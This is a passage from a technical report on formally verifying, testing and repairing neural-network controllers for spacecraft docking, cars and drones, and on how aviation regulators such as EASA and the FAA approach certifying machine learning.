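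Long runs with frequent decisions remain difficult to verify. In a cartpole problem with 500 decisions, CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced each starting range to 40% of its original width. No tool has solved the full spacecraft-docking problem, although it has only four state variables. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure of them grows out of control within 40 seconds.

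## Spacecraft docking and the repair of unsafe controllers

Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes what engineers can do once a verifier has found a counterexample. They can retrain the network in the hope that a proof will then succeed, split the faulty region into smaller ones and try to certify those, or leave the network unchanged and guard it with a monitor where it fails.

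One attempt to train a network so that it could be formally verified dealt with spacecraft docking, the problem that no tool in the closed-loop competition has fully solved.

### The docking task

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark in which a 12-kilogram spacecraft, moving in a plane, has to dock with another. The network reads the craft's position (x, y) relative to the target and its velocity in each direction, and sets two thrusts of up to 1 newton each. One second of full thrust in one direction changes the velocity by only about 0.08 metres per second, so the craft has to start braking early.

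The craft must obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

This allows a speed of about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres from the target and 0.2 at the target. The craft must also eventually enter a square 0.7 metres wide around the target.

The team began with the benchmark's own network, which has two layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and in many regions Marabou found counterexamples no matter how many steps ahead it checked. In one counterexample, the craft starts almost at rest, 0.74 metres from the target, and moves steadily away for many steps before turning round. The craft may still dock after such a run, but its irregular progress makes it hard to prove anything about its behaviour.

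Mandal and colleagues therefore changed the training to suit the proof. They cut the network to two layers of 20 ReLUs, started the craft within 5 metres of the target instead of 150, and removed the speed and the speed limit from the network's inputs. They also rewarded progress in the Manhattan distance d = |x| + |y|, which is easier for a verifier than the straight-line distance because it contains no squares or roots. If d′ is the distance one step earlier, the reward for progress is

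2 · (2^(−d/5) − 2^(−d′/5)) + 2 · (2^(−2d) − 2^(−2d′))

Moving from 5 metres to 4.5 earns about 0.07, and moving from 1 metre to 0.5 earns about 0.63, so the last stretch matters most. The new network flew almost straight to the target from the same starting state as before. The team made all the changes together, so the result does not show how much each one helped.

### Proof by k-induction

k-induction extends the result of bounded model checking from k steps to runs of any length by proving two things: the first k states of every run are good, and any k good states in a row, wherever they occur, are followed by another good one.

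Suppose a system has five states, starts in state 0 and cycles through states 0, 1 and 2. State 3 leads to state 4, which is a crash, but no state leads to state 3. To prove with k = 1 that the system never crashes, we would have to show that every good state leads to another good state. This fails because state 3 is good but leads to the crash, even though the system never reaches it. With k = 2, the proof succeeds. The only pairs of consecutive good states are 0–1, 1–2 and 2–0, and a good state follows each of them. The run starts with states 0 and 1, which are both good, so every later state is good too.

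To prove that the spacecraft would arrive, the docking team needed a quantity that keeps falling. They used Marabou to prove that from every state in a given range, after some number of steps k, either the Manhattan distance or the sum of the two speeds |ẋ| + |ẏ| has fallen by at least a small amount ε. They included speed because a craft that starts out moving away has to brake before it can come back, so its distance rises at first.

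The craft must at some point move closer, because if the distance never fell, the sum of the speeds would have to fall by ε again and again. If the sum started at 0.4 metres per second and ε were 0.01, it would be negative after 41 falls, and a sum of speeds cannot be negative.

The proof covered positions up to 25 metres from the target in each direction and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. The team divided this range into 25 regions and split those on which Marabou ran out of time, which gave 71 regions in total. Marabou proved the property in all of them, with k between 1 and 12. Regions near the target were the hardest. Half of the regions took less than two seconds each, and the slowest took 72 minutes.

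Mandal and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of liveness, a requirement that something eventually happens, but acknowledge that it does not prove the craft will arrive. A craft that alternated between 10 metres away at 0.1 metres per second and 9 metres away at 0.2 would satisfy the property forever without docking, because its distance would fall on the way in and its speed would fall on the way out. Ruling this out requires a further proof that a craft moving closer will keep getting closer, which the team left to future work. The argument also assumes that the craft stays within the range that Marabou checked.

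### Attempts that failed

The team tried several other approaches. Polar coordinates made the property very simple, because the distance to the target is a single variable, but they also made the equations of motion too nonlinear for the tools. Reachability analysis failed both forwards from the starting states and backwards from the target, because the team could not find suitable sets of states to link the two.

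They also divided the states into cells and used Marabou to find which cells the craft could move between in one step. If no path through the cells looped or left the grid, every run would have to end at the target. They found loops, and every cell had a path out of the grid. Some of these paths are false alarms. For example, a craft may enter a cell near one edge, while only a craft at the far edge can drift away from the target. The grid still joins the two moves into one path, which no real craft could follow. Using smaller cells did not solve this problem.

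### Certificates

Certificates worked better. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, used them to prove both arrival and safety. A certificate is a function V that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state, where α is greater than β.
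- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

If V starts at or below β, it can only decrease during the run, so the run never enters an unsafe state. V also has a lowest possible value, so it cannot decrease forever, and the run must reach the goal.

For example, suppose a craft moving along a line halves its distance p from the target at every step. It starts within 10 metres of the target, must stay within 11 and has arrived when it is within 0.5. The distance p is then a certificate, with β = 10 and α = 11. Each step outside the goal lowers p by at least 0.25, which proves that the craft arrives within 38 steps, although it needs at most five.

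Each condition concerns at most one step, so the verifier does not need k copies of the controller. Finding V is the hard part. The team trained a second network, with two layers of 30 ReLUs, as the certificate, and adjusted it together with the controller. Marabou then searched for states that violated a condition. The team added several points near each counterexample to the training data, so that the networks would learn the right behaviour near that state as well as at the state itself, and trained again. They repeated this until Marabou found no more counterexamples or 12 hours had passed.

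The basic method produced a proof in only one of 25 trials. It did better when the team fixed V by hand at the goal and in the unsafe states, so that the network had to learn V only for the states in between. They then built chains of controllers, in which an outer controller only has to bring the craft to where the next one's certificate applies. Each trial in the table is an attempt to train the last controller in a chain, and each time is the sum of the fastest successful trials for each controller.

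| Width of starting square | Controllers in chain | Successful trials | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.2 hours |
| 6 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 hours |
| 8 m | 1 | 0 of 5 | timed out |
| 8 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.6 hours |
| 14 m | 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.5 hours |
| 22 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.7 hours |

These proofs of arrival and safety are complete in the model, but even the largest square is small compared with the benchmark's 150 metres. The proofs also give no useful deadline for arrival. The team set ε to 10⁻⁷, and at that rate, with one decision per second, V would take almost four months to fall by 1, whereas most networks trained on this task docked in under a minute in simulation.

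### Turning a violated formula into a reward

Besides retraining on counterexamples, engineers can change the reward. In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch derive the change from the formula that a runtime monitor checks. For the crude car introduced earlier, the formula is p + T·v > 0, and they treat the left side as a safety margin. With a gap of 10 metres and T = 1 second, closing the gap at 8 metres per second gives a margin of 2 metres, and closing it at 12 gives −2.

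The reward includes the margin only when it is negative, so a bad decision with a margin of −2 loses the car 2 points even if no crash follows. Positive margins are left out because rewarding them could teach the car to be needlessly cautious.

The penalty needs to be scaled carefully because one formula can mix metres with metres per second squared. Qian and Mitsch suggest cubing negative margins to make violations count for more, so −2 becomes −8. But cubing also turns −0.5 into −0.125, so it weakens the penalty for any violation smaller than one unit. Training still maximises an average whatever the penalty, so the new network also needs to be verified.

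Mitsch proposes doing the same for arrival by rewarding the measure of progress used in a proof. The docking team's reward, which is based on Manhattan distance, comes close to this.

### When the mistake comes before the violation

Suppose a car drives at 30 metres per second towards a parked car 100 metres away, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second.

| Seconds before braking | Gap left | Result |
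|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 m | stops with 10 m to spare |
| 1 | 70 m | hits the parked car at 14 m/s |
| 2 | 40 m | hits it at 22 m/s |
| 3 | 10 m | hits it at 28 m/s |

If the car never brakes, it crashes in the fourth second, but preventing the crash requires changing its first action. Retraining the network on the state just before the crash would give it an example in which no action can prevent the crash. A control envelope solves this by marking the last point at which braking still works, but someone has to derive the envelope first.

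Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automated the search for the right moment. Their method, ReachECO, works as follows:

1. Follow the set of possible states forwards until part of it could become unsafe.
2. Look for a different action there that keeps every possible next state safe.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action that allows the system to stay safe for one step longer. Repeat as often as necessary.
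4. Combine the changes into one controller that stays close to the original.
5. Verify again from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

Combining the changes can be difficult because two repairs may require different actions in the same place. ReachECO then searches further back for other solutions, and returns "unknown" if it reaches the start without finding one. It also records states from which it has proved that no available action can prevent a violation, and treats them as unsafe from then on. On a small car-following problem, this cut the average time from 163 seconds to 29.

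ReachECO works only on controllers that divide the states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. An ordinary ReLU network does not do this, because its output can vary continuously. Kresse and colleagues used Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which learn by gradual adjustment as neural networks do but run as logic circuits built from small lookup tables. Engineers can change the action in one cell of such a controller without affecting any other cell, whereas changing a single weight in a neural network can alter its output over much of its input range.

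### What ReachECO repaired

Kresse and colleagues tested the method on car following, the docking problem and a car that steers around two obstacles. All nine controllers passed verification afterwards.

| Controller | Safe test runs before repair | Actions changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following (five controllers) | 67–88% | 8% of states | 2 seconds |
| Docking 1 | 100% | 5 cells | 15 minutes |
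| Docking 2 | 100% | none | 23 minutes |
| Docking 3 | 76% | 3,309 cells | 65 minutes |
| Obstacle course | 100% | 39 cells | 42 seconds |

In the docking experiments, the spacecraft started 70 to 120 metres from the target in each direction, a range that includes the whole competition problem. ReachECO tracked every possible run for more than 850 steps, until all had docked within the speed limit. Even for the third controller, the repair changed less than 0.001% of the cells. But the competition's own network is still unverified, because Kresse and colleagues trained new controllers of a kind that is easier to analyse.

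A certified controller can still fail outside the certified range. The second docking controller needed no repair, yet 4.4% of its runs were unsafe when started from points all around a circle with a radius of 130 metres.

It is unclear whether the obstacle-course controller needed repair. The original had no unsafe runs in 1,000, and the test runs almost never entered some of the cells that ReachECO changed. Those cells may have contained rare dangers, or the analysis may have overestimated where the car could go. The car-following controllers did have faults, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after the repair. But that task is much easier than the highway one, because the car ahead never changes speed and the follower can brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

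All three tasks have at most four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge. Real docking is also harder than the benchmark. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) describes a learned method for docking with more state variables. However, the method assumes that there are no disturbances and that the target does not tumble, and its network has not yet been verified.

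### Verifying again after a repair

Repairing one failure can create another, because changing an action sends the system into states it would not otherwise have visited, where the controller's old actions may be unsafe. Retraining is riskier because it can change actions everywhere. After Prebet and colleagues retrained the highway network on emergency stops, it passed all its tests but still had thousands of counterexample regions.

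Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with retraining on the car-following task. In some comparisons, they supplied the exact boundary beyond which a crash is unavoidable.

| Method | Boundary supplied | Verified | Time | States with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining cell-based controllers on counterexamples | yes | yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining ReLU networks on counterexamples | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
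| ReachECO | no | yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Retraining ReLU networks with a safety reward | no | no | 47 s | 41% |

Retraining on counterexamples worked here, as it did for the docking certificates. In both cases the researchers verified the whole property after every round, and neither loop is certain to end. Retraining also changed so many of the controller's actions that earlier test results would be weak evidence of how the new controller behaves.

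Retraining failed with a safety reward equal to the smallest gap to the car ahead so far in the run. At every checkpoint, some runs that started near the boundary ended in a crash. This does not rule out Qian and Mitsch's approach, whose margin also depends on where the car is heading.

REASSURE, a method that attaches small corrective networks to a ReLU network, made the smallest change, altering the action in only 1.2% of states. The verifier could not handle the patched network, so its safety in the closed loop is unknown.

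The new check also has to include requirements that the old controller already met. Before turning to certificates, Mandal and colleagues trained docking networks of seven sizes and ran each one 4,000 times. The smallest, with two layers of four neurons, obeyed the speed limit in every run but docked in only 10% of them. If engineers repaired a speeding controller and then checked only its speed, they could end up with one that rarely docks.

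## What testing can establish and what aircraft certification requires

The smallest docking network obeyed the speed limit in all 4,000 of its test runs. A short calculation shows how much confidence such a record deserves. If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The probability of n clean runs drops to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n, so after n clean runs engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. This bound is 0.075% for the docking network and 0.3% for the retrained highway network, which had 1,000 clean runs. One failure in the n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

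Designers of large airliners have to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without one, or some 340,000 years. A thousand computers, each simulating flight at a thousand times real speed, would finish in about four months. But the result would apply to the simulator, and it is very hard to show that a simulator is accurate enough to predict events this rare.

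Random testing is also unlikely to find a small failing region when a network has many inputs. Suppose a network takes eight numbers as input, as the flight-tested Boeing network does, and fails only when each number lies in one particular hundredth of its range. The failing region fills 0.01⁸ of the input space, or one part in 10¹⁶. At a million random inputs per second, the first hit would take about 300 years on average. If the region instead spanned half of each range, it would fill 1/256 of the space, and 1,000 random inputs would have a 98% chance of hitting it at least once.

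A failure region that occupies a tiny share of the input space doesn't necessarily pose a tiny risk, because the controller's actions affect which states the aircraft reaches. A policy could steer the aircraft into that region on every flight.

### The bound covers only the situations sampled

The 3/n bound applies to runs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Engineers can correct for a known difference between the tests and operation. If no situation is more than k times as common in operation as in the tests, the failure rate in operation is at most k times the rate in the tests. For example, if emergency stops happen in 1 in 10,000 test runs but on 1 in 100 real trips, k is at least 100, and a bound of 0.3% rises to at least 30%. For a situation that the tests could never produce, no k is large enough, so the tests give no bound.

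A learned controller's test results can depend heavily on the test conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides on a US Army-funded project, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report that a drone with a learned controller kept its minimum distance from obstacles in 100% of baseline runs. Its success rate fell to 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. Adding wind to the training raised the success rate in heavy wind to 95%.

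The same team also uses a hazard analysis to think of situations worth testing. Analysts divide the task into subtasks and consider what would happen if the controller left out an action, took it in the wrong context, took it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon. By doing this, they could discover the missing requirement that a car must not stop in an empty lane.

The bound also holds only if the tests are new to the controller. If engineers retrain it after a failure and rerun the old tests, a clean result may show only that the controller has learned those cases.

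### What testing does well

The 3/n bound does not depend on the size of the network, so a thousand clean runs are as informative about a network with a billion weights as about one with a hundred. By contrast, the largest network that any of the studies above searched over its whole range of relevant states had 512 ReLUs.

Tests can also run the complete system, with its real software, delays and sensors, and they need no simplified equations of motion. The proofs about the racing car assumed that every laser beam would return the distance that geometry predicts, and only real driving showed how often that was false. People watching a test can also notice a problem that no requirement covers, as happened with the car that stopped on an empty road.

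### Searching for failures on purpose

Most runs in random testing cover uneventful situations. Falsification uses the result of each run to choose the next one. The engineer defines a margin, a number that is negative exactly when the property fails, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run minus the required distance. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the starting state or the disturbances to lower the margin. The search that found the endlessly spinning pendulum worked in much the same way, but used the return instead of a margin.

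This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. In the earlier airship illustration, a crash required ten gusts in a row, each from the most harmful tenth of the range. Random testing would need about ten billion attempts to produce one such sequence. If every harmful gust measurably lowers the margin, a search can find the harmful gusts one at a time. Trying one gust from each tenth of the range at each of the ten steps takes 100 attempts.

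Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed for the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, also considers how likely a failure is. A second learning algorithm controls disturbances such as the wind, sensor errors or the intruder's turns. It receives a reward for causing a failure, plus the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance. Suppose a car crashes either after the vehicle ahead brakes hard three times, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or after a burst tyre with a probability of 1 in a million. In base 10, the logarithms add up to −3 for the braking and −6 for the tyre, so the braking earns a higher reward. The search gives engineers a likely failure to fix first, but it does not give them the total probability of failure.

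Both methods can miss failures that exist. The toy network used earlier to explain Marabou,

y = max(0, x) − 12 · max(0, x − 0.9),

must never have a negative output, and it breaks this rule only for x above 0.982. A search that starts at x = 0.5 and always moves towards lower outputs goes left, arrives at x = 0, where y is 0, and stops there. Starting from more points would help, but for a large network nobody knows how many are enough. The gradient attack on the robot policies, which started from one point each time, missed about a third of the violations that Marabou found.

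A search that finds no faults therefore does not prove that a controller is safe. It doesn't even support the 3/n bound, because its runs are not drawn independently. Engineers can use a guided search to find faults and a separate set of random runs to estimate the failure rate.

### Statistical verification of a cartpole and a drone

Statistical verification uses independent random runs and a confidence level fixed in advance. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) applied it to a cartpole and a drone with 12 state variables. A controller passed if testing showed with 99% confidence that its probability of breaking a safety limit was at most 1%. If no run breaks a limit, 459 runs are enough, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01.

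The Curr-ES method begins with a small region of starting states in which a simple controller is provably stable, according to a linear model of the machine. It trains a network on runs from that region and then tests it on new ones. When runs fail, it adds them to the training set, trains the network further and restarts the test from zero. Once the network passes, the method enlarges the region in one direction and repeats the cycle.

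Curcio and colleagues compared the result with four policies trained by versions of SAC, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. All four had reached similar average returns by the end of training. The table gives the estimated percentage of runs that broke a safety limit:

| Policy | Cartpole, initial region | Cartpole, enlarged region | Drone, initial region | Drone, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
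| Curr-ES | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 13.7 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| SAC, reward based on stability | 2.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 15.0 |
| SAC, penalties for unsafe states | 2.6 | 7.1 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| SAC, correcting a simple controller | 5.0 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 40.7 |

Curr-ES and plain SAC again had similar average returns but very different worst cases. In the initial cartpole region, the lowest return was 453 for Curr-ES and 8 for plain SAC. The comparison favours Curr-ES, however, because only Curr-ES trained on failures that the verification had found.

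The enlarged regions were 6.14 times the initial size for the cartpole and 224 times for the drone. These are presumably ratios of volumes, in which case each region grew by an average of only about 57% in each direction. The cartpole has four state variables and the drone has 12, and both 6.14^(1/4) and 224^(1/12) are about 1.57.

A pass is also weaker evidence than it may appear. One violation in 100 runs is far too many for an aircraft. Each new attempt gives an unsafe network up to a 1% chance of passing by luck, so confidence in a pass is below 99% if it followed many failed attempts.

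The guarantee covers only the sampled simulator and starting states. In the drone experiments, two policies that had passed in the initial region failed to complete a course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, and one of them crashed. Policies from the end of training completed a course on the real drone, even with a powerful fan blowing at it. The simple controller with the mathematical proof failed in the fan's wind because its linear model did not describe the drone well enough.

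### Why aviation asks for more than passed tests

Certification requires conclusions about situations that nobody tested. Wojton and Porter's *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (2020) gives the example of a vehicle that has to stay on a road. Testers might vary how strongly the road's edge stands out from its surroundings and find that the vehicle always avoids the edge. But if the vehicle is reacting to a rise in the ground there, those tests don't show whether it would stay on a road with flat edges. Wojton and Porter argue that testers can generalise only if they understand what causes the system's decisions.

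Engineers can read the code of ordinary software. Aircraft certification requires them to show that the code contains no unintended functions, and one of their main tools for this is structural coverage, a record of which parts of the code the tests have run.

Suppose a braking program still contains a line from development that releases the brakes when a sensor reads exactly 999. Engineers write their tests from the requirements, and no requirement mentions 999, so no test uses it and the coverage record shows that the line never ran. The engineers then have to explain why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the line may not belong in the program. Cofer quotes the official explanation of the rules for aircraft software, in which one purpose of coverage analysis is to help show "absence of unintended functions".

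For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the rule is "brake when the gap is short and shrinking", three tests are enough: one where both conditions are true, one where only the first is false, and one where only the second is false. According to slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, testers cannot apply this criterion to neural networks.

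### Full coverage of a network

A network repeats the same few operations for every neuron, so practically any input runs all of its code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that a single test can therefore achieve 100% code coverage.

Stricter coverage measures don't solve the problem. The toy network has two linear pieces, one for x below 0.9 and one for x above it. Tests at x = 0.5 and x = 0.95 cover both pieces, and the network passes both tests, with outputs of 0.5 and 0.35. But it fails for x above 0.982, on the same piece as the second test.

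Coverage therefore cannot expose the unintended behaviour that Cofer describes in his talk on unknown unknowns. The same weights produce a network's good and bad outputs, so a new input may activate the neurons in a new combination and produce a dangerous output even if the tests exercised every part of the network. Tracing code back to requirements, another standard check, doesn't help either, because no individual weight represents a design decision.

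In his 2023 talk, Cofer proposed starting with two kinds of network that avoid the worst of these difficulties. The first kind does jobs where failure would have only minor effects, so regulators could treat it as a black box and rely mainly on tests. The second has a few well-defined numerical inputs, and Cofer thinks engineers could justify even its most critical uses with formal methods, other mathematical arguments or extremely dense data. He does not expect complex networks, such as those that process images, to meet this standard yet.

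Dense testing can prove a network safe if engineers also know how fast its output can change. The toy network's output never changes by more than 11 times the change in its input. If testers try inputs 0.01 apart, every untested input lies within 0.005 of a tested one, and their outputs differ by at most 0.055. A network with this limit is therefore safe if every tested output is at least 0.055. The toy network fails this test at x = 0.99, where its output is −0.09. This spacing requires 101 tests for one input variable, but about 10¹⁶ for eight.

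### Certification rules in late 2026

Aviation grades software by the effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Level C is for major effects and level D for minor ones. The table lists the main documents on machine learning. The European dates come from a paper by the European regulator, EASA (2026), for a September conference of aviation authorities. The dates for the joint standard come from *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for its half of the committee writing the standard.

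| Document | Scope | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | supervised and unsupervised learning | published March 2024 |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | specifications for trustworthy AI | proposed November 2025 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | adds reinforcement learning | published for comment June 2026 |
| Joint standard ED-324 / ARP6983 | supervised learning, up to level C | draft, due 31 December 2026 |
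| Report on reinforcement learning for ED-324 | what the standard lacks for such systems | draft, due 30 June 2027 |
| US roadmap for AI safety | principles, with case-by-case approval | published 2024 |

EASA's November 2025 proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act. EASA intends it to support AI first in the areas of aviation that the act identifies and later in others. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's September paper lists only the first.

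### What the European regulator asks for

In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, EASA asks applicants to define the range of conditions in which a network will operate, show that their data represents that range, and verify that the trained network is stable throughout it. They also have to give a numerical bound on how much worse the network could perform on new data than on its training data. One formula that EASA offers for this difference is

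√( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the allowed probability of error, and d measures how many different patterns a type of network can fit. With d = 5,000, a million examples and δ = 5%, the bound is about 17 percentage points, which is too large to be useful in a safety case. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks. It suggests using a large separate test set instead, which requires the kind of calculation shown at the start of this section.

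EASA calls formal methods promising for showing that a network copes with adverse conditions, and suggests using them to find inputs that make the network fail, which engineers could then add to the training data. But it says that in current research the methods appear "limited to local evaluations". That assessment is still broadly right for large networks, but it was already too pessimistic for small ones in 2024, when Teuber and colleagues searched the whole input range of their collision-avoidance networks.

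Collins Aerospace argued for a larger role for formal methods in a 2023 project with EASA. It applied them to a network that estimates how long a machine part will last, and proposed them as a way to meet several of the agency's objectives. The project team checked whether the network was stable and robust, and whether its output always moved in the expected direction when an input changed.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none at levels A or B. EASA also won't relax the requirements for a network merely because it is part of a larger system, so adding a runtime monitor may not reduce the evidence needed for the network itself. Issue 03 would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026), but it was still a proposal when comments closed on 12 August.

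### The joint standard and the US regulator

SAE International, a US-based engineering body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working on a common standard since 2019. Their August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after reviewers sent about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft. The target has since moved to the end of December.

The first issue of the standard excludes reinforcement learning, which the committee plans to cover in a second. The networks that imitate collision-avoidance tables were trained by supervised learning, so the standard could apply to them if their function were level C or below. The Boeing network learned by trial and error, so it would not be covered until the second issue. In the outline of the standard that Cofer presented in 2023, applicants would have to show that the trained network has no unintended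 behaviour. The committee describes the draft as based on objectives, so a formal proof could presumably be one way to meet them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started by assessing individual products instead of writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its first case, a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance.

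As of 2025, the FAA was concerned that the joint standard concentrates on how engineers develop a network and does not cover the finished network enough. The FAA expected applicants to set requirements for six network characteristics: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and coverage of the input range by data. Formal methods could contribute most directly to the evidence on sensitivity, by proving local robustness.

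The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour is narrower than the one used here, covering only outputs for inputs outside the network's intended operating conditions. Collision-avoidance networks are meant to handle head-on encounters, so a wrong turn during one would count as an error in intended behaviour. The measure of expected error should then include that wrong turn, but if the measure is an average, a rare and dangerous mistake will barely change it.
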